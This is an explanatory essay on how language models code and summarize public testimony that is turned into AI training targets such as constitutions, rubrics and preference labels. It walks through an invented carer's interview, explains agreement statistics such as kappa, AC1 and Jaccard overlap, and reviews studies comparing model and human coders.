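# How faithfully language models code and summarize human testimony that becomes a training target

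## From what people say to what a model is trained on

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. The companies that build these models have to decide how the models should behave, including which requests to refuse, how frank to be, and how to handle a question with no safe answer. Developers make many of these choices themselves, but they and outside researchers now also ask the public about them in interviews, open-ended surveys and consultations where people reply in their own words. These replies are testimony, and so are the reasons people write for preferring one model answer to another.

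Raw testimony is hard to train on because it is long, repetitive and contradictory, and little of it takes the form of an instruction. Someone has to convert it into a training target, which is whatever a model has to satisfy in training or testing, such as a written principle or a scoring list. Language models now do much of this conversion, and one can at least partly check whether the resulting target still matches what people said.

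People use machines to code and summarize testimony because there is so much of it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on 80,508 interviews in 70 languages, which the company's Claude model conducted within a week. At ten minutes a transcript, one reader would need about 13,400 hours, or nearly seven working years, to read them all once. Machine labelling is also cheap. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had eight language models label 13,166 passages from interviews in one organisation. At the prices they report, a single pass over all the passages costs between $7 and $118, depending on the model. Governments also receive large volumes of comments and complaints. In *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Noveck (2026) argues that what limits governments is shifting from whether they can afford to listen to whether they know how. She also argues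 that compressing what people said is never neutral, because it determines what an institution comes to know.

### One answer, six stages

Suppose an interviewer, human or machine, asks a woman who looks after her elderly mother how an AI model should answer questions about medicines. "Give me a straight answer," she says. "When I ask about Mum's tablets I don't want it telling me to ring the doctor. But if it isn't sure, it has to say so." The interviewer asks whether the model should talk to everybody like that. "Not my son. He's fifteen, he'd just do whatever it said."

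The carer in this invented example has one wish and two reservations. The reservations are that the model must admit doubt and that her son should not get the same treatment. Her answer must now go through six stages.

*Asking* comes first. The exception for her son came out only because the interviewer asked a follow-up question, and no later step could have recovered it otherwise. The order of questions also matters. Anthropic's interviews asked about people's hopes before their worries, and Anthropic concedes that this may have led people to dwell on the positive.

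Cleaning testimony can remove some of its meaning. It involves transcribing speech, translating it where necessary, taking out names, discarding bad records and cutting the rest into passages. Tamme and colleagues began with 1,542 raw records and kept 668 interviews after removing duplicates, test runs and anything with fewer than two turns or 30 words from the respondent. The carer's 42 words in two turns would pass that filter. A man who said only "Leave medicines alone, it's not a doctor" would be excluded, though his view is clear. The team also removed the interviewer's questions before the models read anything, and acknowledge that this can obscure meaning. In the carer's case, it would leave "Not my son" with nothing to show what the son is an exception to. An overzealous anonymizer could also replace "He's fifteen" with "a family member", which would remove the son's age and therefore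 the carer's reason.

*Coding* means attaching short labels, or codes, to passages according to their content. A codebook lists the codes and the rule for applying each. Tamme and colleagues had their models write codebooks in which every code had a label, a definition, a rule for what it covers, a rule for near misses it excludes, and an example. A codebook for the carer's interview might contain the code "direct medical information", which covers any wish for a substantive reply about treatment and excludes wishes about tone.

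In deductive coding, researchers apply a codebook they settled in advance, based on a theory or on the questions a developer wants answered. In inductive coding, they derive the codes from the material. *Human-LLM Collaborative Inductive Coding for Conceptualizing K-12 Educator AI Use* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows a traditional three-step sequence. In open coding, a reader labels passages as ideas turn up. Axial coding then groups related labels into categories, and selective coding fits the categories into one structure. Many projects combine inductive and deductive coding by building a codebook from a sample and then applying it to the rest of the material.

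Both deductive and inductive coding can lose part of what the carer said. A deductive codebook without a code for "it depends who is asking" can only put her point about her son in a leftover category. An inductive codebook varies with who drafts it. Given the same interviews and instructions, the eight models produced codebooks that averaged between 15 and 25 codes, depending on the model. The number of labels allowed per person also matters. Anthropic's classifiers gave every interviewee a single main wish but allowed several concerns. Under a one-label rule, the carer is coded as "direct medical information", the same as someone who wants straight answers unconditionally.

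*Summarizing* condenses her answer. An extractive summary consists of selected quotations, and an abstractive one puts the content into new words. "Give me a straight answer" would be an extractive summary of the carer that uses only her words but omits both her reservations. An abstractive summary could be more complete ("wants direct answers about medicines, with doubts admitted, but not for her teenage son"), but the reader would have to trust the paraphrase. Even examples chosen to showcase a method can lose small details. In *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), a language model broke people's free-text statements of values into separate principles. In the printed example, a person gives four instructions, the last of them "Always be respectful." The model produced three principles, none of which explicitly mentions respect. "Friendly and uplifting"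 arguably covers it, but the person evidently thought it worth its own sentence.

*Merging* combines her summary with everybody else's. In the pipeline that Bell and colleagues built, software converts each principle into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings lie close together, and groups neighbours into clusters. A language model then summarizes only the five statements nearest the centre of each cluster, because summaries of whole large clusters sometimes turned into long lists of details. But reservations tend to be among the details far from the centre. If four hundred people want straight answers about health and eleven of them make an exception for teenagers, the five most central statements will probably not mention teenagers.

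*Writing the target* is the last step. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts how researchers in Collective Constitutional AI, a project that trained a model on principles from around 1,000 people in the United States, reworded public statements into the form "Choose the response that is more X." Suppose the merged statement reads "People want direct answers about health, with doubts admitted." The carer's contribution would then become something like "Choose the response that is more direct and more open about doubt." She wanted the model to admit doubt when there was some, but this wording has lost her "if", so a model trained on it can be rewarded for hedging everywhere, which is close to what she was complaining about.

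### Constitutions, rubrics and preference labels

How much of a reservation can survive depends on the form of the training target. A constitution, or model specification, sets out principles in ordinary language. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) describes the two steps of the original method, Constitutional AI. A model first learns from answers revised to fit the constitution. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards answers that earn a higher score, using feedback based on the constitution instead of human ratings. Anthropic, in its post introducing a new constitution for Claude, says that Claude itself also uses the document to create training data for later models, including suitable responses and rankings of possible responses.

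A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring an answer. A judge model, meaning a language model that grades other models' output, scores the answer on each criterion, and the weighted sum serves as the reward in training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general formula, which in simplified notation is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

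where each s is the score on one criterion and each w its weight.

Adding up weighted scores can undo a reservation that has survived every earlier stage. If "answers directly" has a weight of 0.7 and "admits doubt" a weight of 0.3, a confident guess that scores 1 on directness and 0 on doubt earns 0.7. A partial answer that states its uncertainty might score 0.5 and 1, and earn 0.65, so training favours the guess. The carer said the model *has to* admit doubt, but a weighted sum lets a high score on directness make up for not admitting it.

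A rubric can also be derived from a constitution, which adds another conversion step. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Claude's constitution into 329 separately scored items. Their experiments used 89 of them, mainly because many of the others rarely applied in the situations they tested, so a criterion can be in a rubric without affecting the reward.

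A preference label records which of two answers a person preferred, but not why. Developers train a model on many such labels, either directly or by first training a second model to predict them and using its predictions as the reward. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user writes a sentence containing two nonsense words, and an annotator prefers the longer of two replies asking for clarification. The annotator wrote that the shorter reply came across as snarky and dismissive, but someone who saw only the label would guess that the annotator likes detail.

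### What counts as fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a code, summary or target matches what the speakers said, with nothing important left out, added or altered. It can fail in three ways, and the carer's answer is short enough to show each in a line:

- Omission, where something she said is missing: "She wants straight answers about medicines, with doubts admitted."
- Insertion, where something she never said has come in: "She wants straight answers, with doubts admitted and her son excepted, because her doctor is hard to reach."
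- Distortion, where something she said has changed: "She wants straight answers, except for her son, and no answer at all when the model is unsure."

The categories overlap slightly. Dropping a condition turns a conditional wish into an unconditional one, so an omission can have the effect of a distortion. It still makes sense to classify this as an omission, because finding it means looking for what is missing.

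That definition depends on what counts as important. Every summary leaves things out, and information that is essential for one purpose can be useless for another. For a training target, a fairly natural test is whether a detail would change how the model ought to behave. By that test, it doesn't matter that the medicine was tablets rather than eye drops, but the summary has to keep the son's age.

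Omissions are also the errors that ordinary checking is worst at finding. For example, a summary might say, "The speaker looks after her mother and asks AI about her medicines. She wants a straight answer, and does not want the model to send her to a doctor." Both sentences are accurate, so someone who checks each against the transcript will pass the summary. But a developer who relies on it could build a model that guesses confidently about drug doses for anyone who asks, including fifteen-year-olds. *LLMs In The Public Sector* (Doshi-Velez and Glassman, 2025) describes the same problem in government work, such as meeting minutes that give the consensus and leave out the dissent, or a case summary that fails to mention that the client is supporting a severely ill relative. Accurate references to the source do not help, because they cover only what the summary includes. To catch the omission,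 a checker has to start from the transcript and look for each thing the carer said in the summary.

Fidelity is separate from representative sampling, which concerns who answered. For its Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) reached 51,993 Americans through the polling firm YouGov and weighted the results to match the population. The sampling was good, but when asked about their hopes and fears, respondents chose from lists of 17 hopes and 20 possible harms, which left hardly any testimony to misreport. The 80,508 interviewees spoke freely, but they were all Claude users who had accepted an invitation. Even flawless coding of their interviews would give a faithful account of only that group.

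Aggregating testimony is a separate step from summarizing it. If another respondent thinks a model should never discuss medicines with anyone, someone has to decide how to weigh that against the carer's wish. The majority view could win, or the target could keep both positions. Beltoft and colleagues propose marking such a provision as contested and printing the minority wording beside the main one. A faithful summary does not make that choice, but it determines which positions are available to choose from. If all eleven people who made an exception for teenagers have been coded as "wants straight answers", the tally will look unanimous and no voting rule can recover the exception. Even a perfect summarizer, though, would not have fixed the biased selection of participants or the trouble aggregating polarized opinions that, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), OpenAI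 ran into in its experiments with public input.

Fidelity also does not require agreeing with the speaker. A developer may well think the carer is wrong about her son, because teenagers do ask about medicines and a vague reply could be more dangerous than a straight one. That argument belongs in the decision about the target, where the developer can see her exception. If the summary omits the exception, the developer overrules her without knowing it.

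## Agreement between language models and human coders

Coding is the stage where fidelity is easiest to measure, because a passage either has a label or does not. Researchers usually give people and a model the same codebook and passages, then count how often their labels match. Most projects that hand their coding to a model rely on this evidence, but the numbers are easy to misread. Human coders make mistakes too, so a match does not prove that a label is right.

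### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of decisions on which two coders match. Suppose a person and a model each read 100 answers about AI and medicines, and mark the ones in which the speaker wants teenagers to get different treatment:

| | Model: yes | Model: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Person: no | 4 | 92 | 96 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two coders match on 93 of 100 answers, so agreement is 0.93. The figure is high mainly because neither coder found anything to mark in 92 of those answers. Of the eight answers that at least one coder marked, they agree on one.

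Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each coder kept the same number of yeses but assigned them at random. The person says yes to 4% of answers and the model to 5%. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002 of the answers and both say no to 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.912, so pₑ is 0.914. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914), about 0.19. On the scale most researchers use, a kappa below 0.2 is slight agreement, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate, 0.6 to 0.8 is substantial, and anything higher is almost perfect.

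Kappa is so low because the code is rare. When both coders say no to nearly every answer, they would agree on most answers by chance. Agreement can therefore exceed chance by at most 0.086, and the seven disagreements reduce that margin by 0.07. With a common code, the same seven disagreements would lower kappa much less. If both coders said yes to 46 answers and both said no to 47, agreement would still be 0.93, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.86.

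Percent agreement and kappa can also differ widely on real data. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding procedure called Smart Coder on 60 interviews with mathematics teachers. GPT-4.1 scored each interview from 0 to 2 on four themes. For covariance, the idea that two quantities change together, the model matched the experts' agreed scores 93% of the time, but kappa was 0.20 and a third measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.97.

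AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance differently. For a yes-or-no code, its pₑ is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yeses. This is small when a code is very rare, so AC1 stays high where kappa collapses. In the invented table it is 0.92. (Ordinary AC1 can never exceed percent agreement, so the 0.97 presumably comes from a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses, though Tang and colleagues do not mention one.)

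Tang and colleagues sensibly recommend reading the measures together, but AC1 can be dangerously high when a model misses rare views. Suppose 11 of 400 people want an exception for teenagers, and a model never applies that code. It would match a perfect human coder on 389 answers, so agreement and AC1 would both be 0.97, while kappa would be 0.

When a code is rare, a few cases can change kappa a lot. When Tang and colleagues ran the model ten times per interview and took the majority score, agreement on covariance rose from 0.93 to 0.97, a net change of about two interviews out of 60, and kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.49.

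Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance in a similar way, but it can handle more than two coders and missing data. For the invented table, alpha is 0.19, the same as kappa.

None of these measures shows whether the model tends to omit codes or insert them, which can only be measured by treating one coder as the reference. If the human coder is right about all 100 answers, the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 1 in 4, or 0.25. Omissions lower this figure. Insertions lower the model's specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unmarked, which is 92 in 96, or 0.96. For testimony that will shape a training target, the sensitivity for each rare code is arguably the most useful number, but studies seldom report it. Some report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the model's marked cases that are correct. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and in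 the table it is 0.22.

### Results with a fixed codebook

Models from 2024 and 2025 already did fairly well when the codes were few and concrete. In *Investigation of the Inter-Rater Reliability between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Borse, Subramaniam and Rebello (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 decide whether each of four themes appeared in each of 204 segments of conversation between students about their physics projects. Kappa against two people's agreed codes was 0.70 for physics concepts, 0.60 for engineering design and 0.55 for students' reflections on their own thinking. These are best-case figures because the team picked the model and settings that scored highest on each theme. They acknowledge that the settings may not carry over to new data.

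Larger codebooks gave worse results. *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 5,072 answers in which members of a German survey panel explained why they take part. Two researchers who independently sorted answers into the 22 categories agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. GPT-4o had an average F1 of about 0.7 across the categories, and small open models from Meta and Mistral did worse. Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on answers that people had already coded did well, with an F1 of 0.87.

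The most discouraging test is Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*. In summer 2025 the polling firm gave Claude Opus 4 a list of 45 codes and 1,166 answers about what was going well in local public schools in Texas. The model differed from the human coders on at least one code in 71% of the answers. This measure is strict because each answer involves 45 yes-or-no decisions. If errors were independent, a model that matched the humans on 97.3% of decisions would match them on all 45 codes in only about 29% of answers, the same share as in this test.

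Still, many of the errors were glaring. Claude Opus 4 coded "sports" as food and nourishment, and "I think Texas public schools are declining" as a positive attitude to public education. It was given the names of the codes without definitions, and had to fill in one large spreadsheet through a chat window. The model can surely tell sports from food, so my guess is that it sometimes mixed up the rows and columns. The firm says definitions and examples might have helped.

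*Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) evaluated Muse, a coding tool from the RAND Corporation, on ten collections that people had already coded, ranging from tweets to transcripts of genocide trials. GPT-4.1, o3 and Grok 3 each rated how well a code fitted a passage, and Muse averaged their ratings. Kappa between Muse and the human coders was 0.61 over 33 codes, and 0.71 for the eleven with clear definitions. For each code, the team chose the cut-off that gave the highest kappa. With a single cut-off for all codes, the overall kappa was 0.55.

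Models from 2026 have done better on ordinary survey answers. The most recent study, *What Should I Do?* (Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2026), covers 726 written answers from software developers about using AI responsibly at work, which is close to the kind of testimony AI companies collect. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and a Gemini Flash model separately coded every answer, and a code was kept if at least two of the three assigned it. Kappa between the models' majority vote and human coding was 0.81 on a sample of 70 answers.

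In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with two human coders almost as closely as they agreed with each other. Alpha between the two people was 0.87 for one set of codes and 0.89 for another, and adding the model as a third coder lowered it to 0.82 and 0.84. Those lower figures include the agreement between the two people, so the model's agreement with each person was probably closer to 0.80.

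In *The As-If Machine* (2026), two human coders agreed with a kappa of 0.80 on a single yes-or-no code, while a model reached 0.71 with one of them and 0.66 with the other. The model agreed more with the coder who had adapted the codebook into its prompt. With only 100 answers, the 95% interval around 0.71 runs from 0.39 to 0.93, so the model's lower agreement could easily be noise.

Samples of this size also contain few examples of rare views. A code that applies to 3% of answers will appear about twice in a sample of 70 and about once in a sample of 30, the size of the validation set for Claude Opus 4.7. A high overall kappa is therefore almost no evidence that the model and human coders agree on that code.

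Human coders often disagree with each other when a codebook is hard, so a model's agreement with them should be compared with their agreement with each other. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders of one set of political texts, while the coders averaged 0.45 with each other. On a second set, GPT-5.5 reached 0.54, compared with 0.56 among the human coders. The models were about as reliable as an additional human coder, but human coders were not very reliable on these tasks.

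In another demanding test, models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models apply 72 codes to messages that teachers sent to an AI assistant. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of codes two coders share on a message divided by the number that either of them used. If a person gives the carer's answer the codes "direct medical information" and "depends who is asking", and a model gives only the first, the overlap is 0.5. This measure gives no credit for the 70 codes that both coders left off. Average overlap was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, and the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.34. An expert who compared the codes without knowing their source had no overall preference for the human ones, so lower overlap does not necessarily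 mean worse coding.

Agreement between human coders also depends on how much they have talked with each other, so "as good as human coders" can describe very different levels of performance. The three people in that study had been through three rounds of joint practice. At RAND, two experienced researchers who classified Muse's errors began with a kappa of 0.11 and reached 0.91 only after several meetings. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026), three people who had spent about 45 minutes on a worked example reached an alpha of 0.46 on 17 codes for how chatbots respond to pushy users. Six language models agreed with each other at 0.66 on the same transcripts.

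| Study | Models | Material | Codes | Agreement between people | Agreement of models with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borse and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 204 segments of student talk | 4 | – | κ 0.55–0.70 |
| von der Heyde and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5,072 German survey answers | 22 | κ 0.91 | F1 about 0.7, or 0.87 fine-tuned |
| Langer Research | Claude Opus 4 | 1,166 survey answers | 45 | – | All codes match in 29% of answers |
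| Matveyenko and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o3 and Grok 3 combined | Ten mixed collections | 33 | – | κ 0.61 |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 60 teacher interviews | 4, scored 0–2 | – | κ 0.49–0.61 with refined instructions |
| *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 survey answers | Two codebooks | α 0.87 and 0.89 | α 0.82 and 0.84 with the model added |
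| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* | GPT-5.5 | Two sets of political texts | Original codebooks | α 0.45 and 0.56 | α 0.44 and 0.54 |
| Liu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,210 teacher messages | 72 | Jaccard 0.52 | Jaccard 0.32–0.34 |
| Parikh | Six models, including Claude Opus 5 | 50 chat transcripts | 17 | α 0.46 | κ 0.21–0.87, depending on the code |
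| Choudhuri and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini Flash by majority | 70 survey answers | One codebook per guideline | – | κ 0.81 |

*Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of exactly 1 for GPT-5.2 on three present-or-absent codes in 23 interviews. That score does not belong in this table because it measures agreement between two runs of the same model with the same prompt, rather than agreement with human coders. A model that made the same mistakes in both runs would also get a kappa of 1.

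The comparison with human coding covers only totals. The model found talk of ethics review boards in 21 of 23 interviews, and the original researcher found it in 22 of 30. Besides covering different numbers of interviews, these similar totals could come from different interviews. The model also counted more separate mentions, 43 or 44 against the researcher's 33. Either the model overcounted or the researcher defined a mention more strictly.

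### What raises and lowers agreement

The concreteness of a code is the most consistent predictor of agreement. In the study of teachers' messages, the overlap between people and models was 0.63 for the code "Grading" and 0.03 for "Professional Development Needs", which a coder usually has to infer. When RAND tested GPT-4o alone, codes for sentiment or for a speaker's intent averaged a kappa of only 0.23. This matters because the parts of testimony that should shape a rule are often less concrete. A model will easily recognize that the carer is talking about medicines, but it is harder for both models and people to tell whether her remark about her son is a general principle about age or a fact about one boy.

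The effect of the number of codes depends partly on how the researcher presents them. Matveyenko and colleagues compared asking about one code at a time with offering a group of related codes. On average, offering the group worked better when it had about six codes or fewer and worse when it had ten or more. Codebooks in which every passage must get exactly one label are an exception. A model that judges "in favour", "against" and "neutral" separately may assign more than one of them, or none, and for codes with constraints like this, offering the options together raised kappa by 0.18. So it probably makes sense to break a 70-code list into small groups of related codes and to tell the model any rule that links the codes.

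Agreement is poor on rare codes, even after allowing for kappa's tendency to be lower when a code is rare. *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* (2025) found that agreement often fell almost to zero on rare codes that were central to the researchers' theory. In the German survey, F1 also tended to be lower for less common categories. Published averages probably overstate agreement, since many leave out rare codes. RAND tested at most the four most frequent codes in each collection, and its researchers say their results give no insight into rare ones.

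The one study above that separates missed codes from wrongly added ones on a large codebook suggests that omission is part of the problem. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models that coded teachers' messages, assigned only 27% of the codes that the human coders did, and left 41% of the messages uncoded, compared with 2% for the human coders. Newer models' errors were more balanced, and Claude Opus 4.8 assigned 50% of the human codes. All five models missed the same 32% of the human codes, so combining the models would not have recovered them, though some of those codes may have been wrong.

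Long passages are usually harder. With the basic version of its refined prompt, the interviews in which GPT-4.1 scored all four themes correctly averaged 108 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in which it made at least one error averaged 200. For covariance, the pattern was sometimes reversed, perhaps because the evidence for it was spread over several remarks. Cutting testimony into short pieces can also cause errors, because a remark like the carer's "Not my son" would be unintelligible in a segment of its own. RAND's tool read segments of about 80 words, and some of its errors came from missing context.

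There is little evidence on whether the language of the testimony affects agreement. Von der Heyde and colleagues note that models did better in earlier studies of English answers than on their German ones, but the earlier studies also covered more familiar topics, so language may not explain the difference. Muse did poorly on Spanish and Catalan tweets, but these were coded under the exactly-one-label rule, which explains at least part of the poor performance. None of these studies tests one codebook across dozens of languages, as would be needed for Anthropic's 80,508 interviews in 70 languages.

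Better prompts improve agreement, though mainly when the codebook is clear. Tang and colleagues refined their instructions by checking disagreements and sharpening the boundaries between scores. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 with the refined instructions, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 with the unrefined ones. Parikh found a similar benefit from revising his codebook after reading transcripts. When six models coded whether a chatbot held its position or gave in, their kappas for agreement with him were 0.84 to 0.91 with the revised codebook, compared with 0.68 to 0.81 with rules he had written beforehand.

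Correcting the model also improves agreement, but slowly. After RAND's researchers gave Muse four of its own errors as examples in each of six rounds, kappa had risen by an average of 0.09. Codes with vague definitions gained the most. However, a model may not follow even a good definition. *When LLMs fall short in Deductive Coding* found that models often relied on their own reading of a code's name. If the carer's code were called "straight answers" instead of "direct medical information", a model might well apply it to people who only want a blunter tone, even if the definition excluded them.

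A small pilot can make a prompt look better than it is. Tang and colleagues used five interviews to choose a prompt, which scored 0.74 on those five but 0.49 on their 60 interviews.

In the German survey, fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.71 with the best ordinary prompt to 0.87. Much of the gain came from catch-all categories such as "no reason", where GPT-4o had often failed to return any code. But the team needed 4,048 hand-coded answers for the fine-tuning. For a single consultation, coding that many could be most of the work the model was supposed to save. With that many coded answers, a language model may not be necessary either. An older and much simpler classifier, trained on about 5,000 of the same answers, had reached a median F1 of 0.83 across categories, compared with at most 0.72 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

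Newer models do not reliably agree more with human coders. GPT-4o clearly trailed the 2026 models on teachers' messages, but in RAND's tests GPT-5 scored 0.58 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.59. Part of the reason may be that inconsistent human codes limit the agreement any model can reach.

### When the model also writes the codes

Inductive coding has no fixed label to match. A person might call a group of answers "ask about age first" while a model calls it "protect minors", and both could be reasonable. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as the same finding, and they have done so in several ways.

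The most direct way to compare a model's codes with human codes is to ask people to match the two lists. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Jennings and colleagues of medical education transcripts. Of the codes that GPT-4 proposed, 31% matched human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were not reasonable. In the same study, GPT-4o reached an average kappa of 0.71 when it applied a human-written codebook.

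Models have improved since then. In Parikh's 2026 experiment, a model that read 40 chat transcripts with no guidance arrived at 15 of his 17 categories. Another, which also had a one-sentence description of the study, found all 17, but it proposed 34 categories in total, and a longer list is more likely to include the right ones. Predicting which categories two readers would apply in the same way was harder. When three other models ranked the 17 categories by how consistently readers would apply them, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual ranking.

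A list of categories can also be too short. Claude Opus 4 made 21 categories from the Texas school answers, while Langer Research's analysts made 45. It put remarks about parents under "community involvement", but the analysts kept the two separate. This may be tolerable for a question about schools, but if a model merged "admit doubt" into "be honest" in the same way, the carer's reservation would be lost before anyone counted the answers.

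Another method compares how coders group the answers and ignores what they name the groups. Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, gave GPT-5.4 and human coders 903 answers from PhD students in Europe. They used the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two coders agree about whether a pair of answers belongs together. Random grouping scores about 0 and identical grouping scores 1. The average was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for the broader themes each coder built from them. Scores for codes ranged from 0.35 on a question about money to 0.85 on "anything else".

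Bergmann and colleagues compare these figures with a human score of 0.68, but that score measures how well one person's codes match the same person's themes. Only one person coded each question, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. The index also doesn't measure whether labels match what people said. If a model grouped exactly the right people but labelled them "want the AI to refuse" when they had asked for straight answers, it would still score 1.

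RAND's researchers compared the wording and structure of whole codebooks, using software that measures similarity of meaning. Codebooks that GPT-4.1 built from scientific abstracts scored about 0.90 against the official categories, and so did codebooks from an older clustering method. Scores under the best and worst settings differed by only about 3%. The researchers take this to mean that the settings hardly matter, but the measure could equally be unable to distinguish a good codebook from a mediocre one.

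Finally, some researchers check whether a model finds the same themes each time. Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, ran three models six times each on one interview with a therapist. Average kappa between runs of the same model was 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study had no human coding for comparison, so these figures measure only consistency, and even the consistency is weaker than the kappas suggest. Gemini found six themes in at least half of its runs, but none in all six. Two appeared in five runs, and the other four in three or four. A developer who ran the model once could easily miss one of these themes without knowing it.

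## Whether agreement with human coders shows that a code is right

A developer who reports that a model matches human coders usually wants readers to conclude that the model understood what people said. That conclusion assumes that trained coders get the meaning right and that the model matches them. Even if both are true for most answers, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because models with the same rate of agreement can differ in accuracy. Suppose a person applies a yes-or-no code correctly to 90 of 100 answers, and a model matches the person on 90. If the ten mismatches are the ten answers the person got wrong, the model is right on all 100. If the model repeats the person's ten mistakes and makes ten more elsewhere, it is right on only 80.

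Researchers distinguish reliability, whether coders would assign the same labels again, from validity, whether the labels capture what they are supposed to. If two coders both file the carer's "Not my son" under "family circumstances", their coding is reliable but omits her exception. The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions about thematic analysis* makes the same point, that agreement scores may show only that two people have had the same training.

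### When the human coders may be wrong

Liu and colleagues had three human coders and five models apply 72 codes to teachers' messages, and put the work of both through the same blind test. The judge was a researcher with a doctorate in education and experience of school teaching, who had taken no part in the coding. In each of 855 comparisons, this expert saw two sets of codes for one message, in random order and with no sign of who or what had produced them. The expert could prefer either set, accept both or reject both.

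In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert chose a side in 515 of these, preferring the person's codes in 265 and the model's in 250, or 51.5% to 48.5%. That is well within what chance would produce. The models differed a good deal from each other, though:

| Model | Average overlap with human coders | How often the expert preferred the model to a person |
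|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37% |

The three models whose codes overlapped most with the human coders' were also the three that the expert liked best, so a team choosing between models could have used overlap as a rough guide. But overlap failed as a way to compare models with people, because the human coders overlapped much more with each other, which would wrongly suggest that the models coded worse.

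Liu and colleagues also put all eight coders on one scale with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates a score for each competitor from its wins and losses. If two coders have scores a and b, the first should win a comparison with probability

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.35, the best human coder 0.29 and GPT-4o −0.52. These scores predict that the expert will prefer Opus over the best human coder about 52% of the time, and over GPT-4o about 71% of the time. Which model did the coding mattered much more than whether a good model or a good human coder did it.

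The human coders agreed with each other fairly well on which messages involved English language skills, with an overlap of 0.48. But when only one of the two sets contained that code, the expert sided with it 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% of the time if a person had. Liu and colleagues conclude that the people shared an overly cautious reading of the code. Caution can explain only part of this, because coders who use a code too sparingly should usually be right when they do use it. The people probably differed from the models over what counted as English language skills, and the expert's view was closer to the models'.

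For 15 codes, the expert clearly favoured the human coders. One was "tiered scaffolding", which means adjusting support for pupils at different levels. The expert endorsed 86% of the disputed uses by human coders and 27% of those by models. These codes depend on a purpose that the teacher only implies.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it seem. Half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed uses. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could be preferred because of the others in its set. The test of human consensus is indirect, because the agreement figures come from about 285 messages that all three people coded, while the expert's preferences come mostly from comparisons of one person's codes with one model's. The expert could also be wrong, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a second expert might have sided with the coders.

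Still, the study makes it hard to treat human consensus as the truth, which matters most when a team uses that consensus to improve a model. Suppose the human coders have agreed to use "depends who is asking" only when a speaker states a general rule. They would all leave the code off the carer's answer because she mentioned only her son. A model that applied the code would score lower, and the team would revise the prompt until the model stopped applying it. Agreement would rise, but the data would no longer record the exception the carer made for her son.

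One way round the problem is to treat the speaker as the authority. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people submit 729 of their own social media posts and mark the emotions each expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Other people then labelled the same posts. Their average F1 against the writers' labels was 0.32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and 0.28 if they differed on at least two of those. Five models, all now old, averaged 0.40. The models found 50% of the emotions the writers had marked, compared with 29% and 24% for the two groups of people. The emotions the models named were correct at least as often as those the people named.

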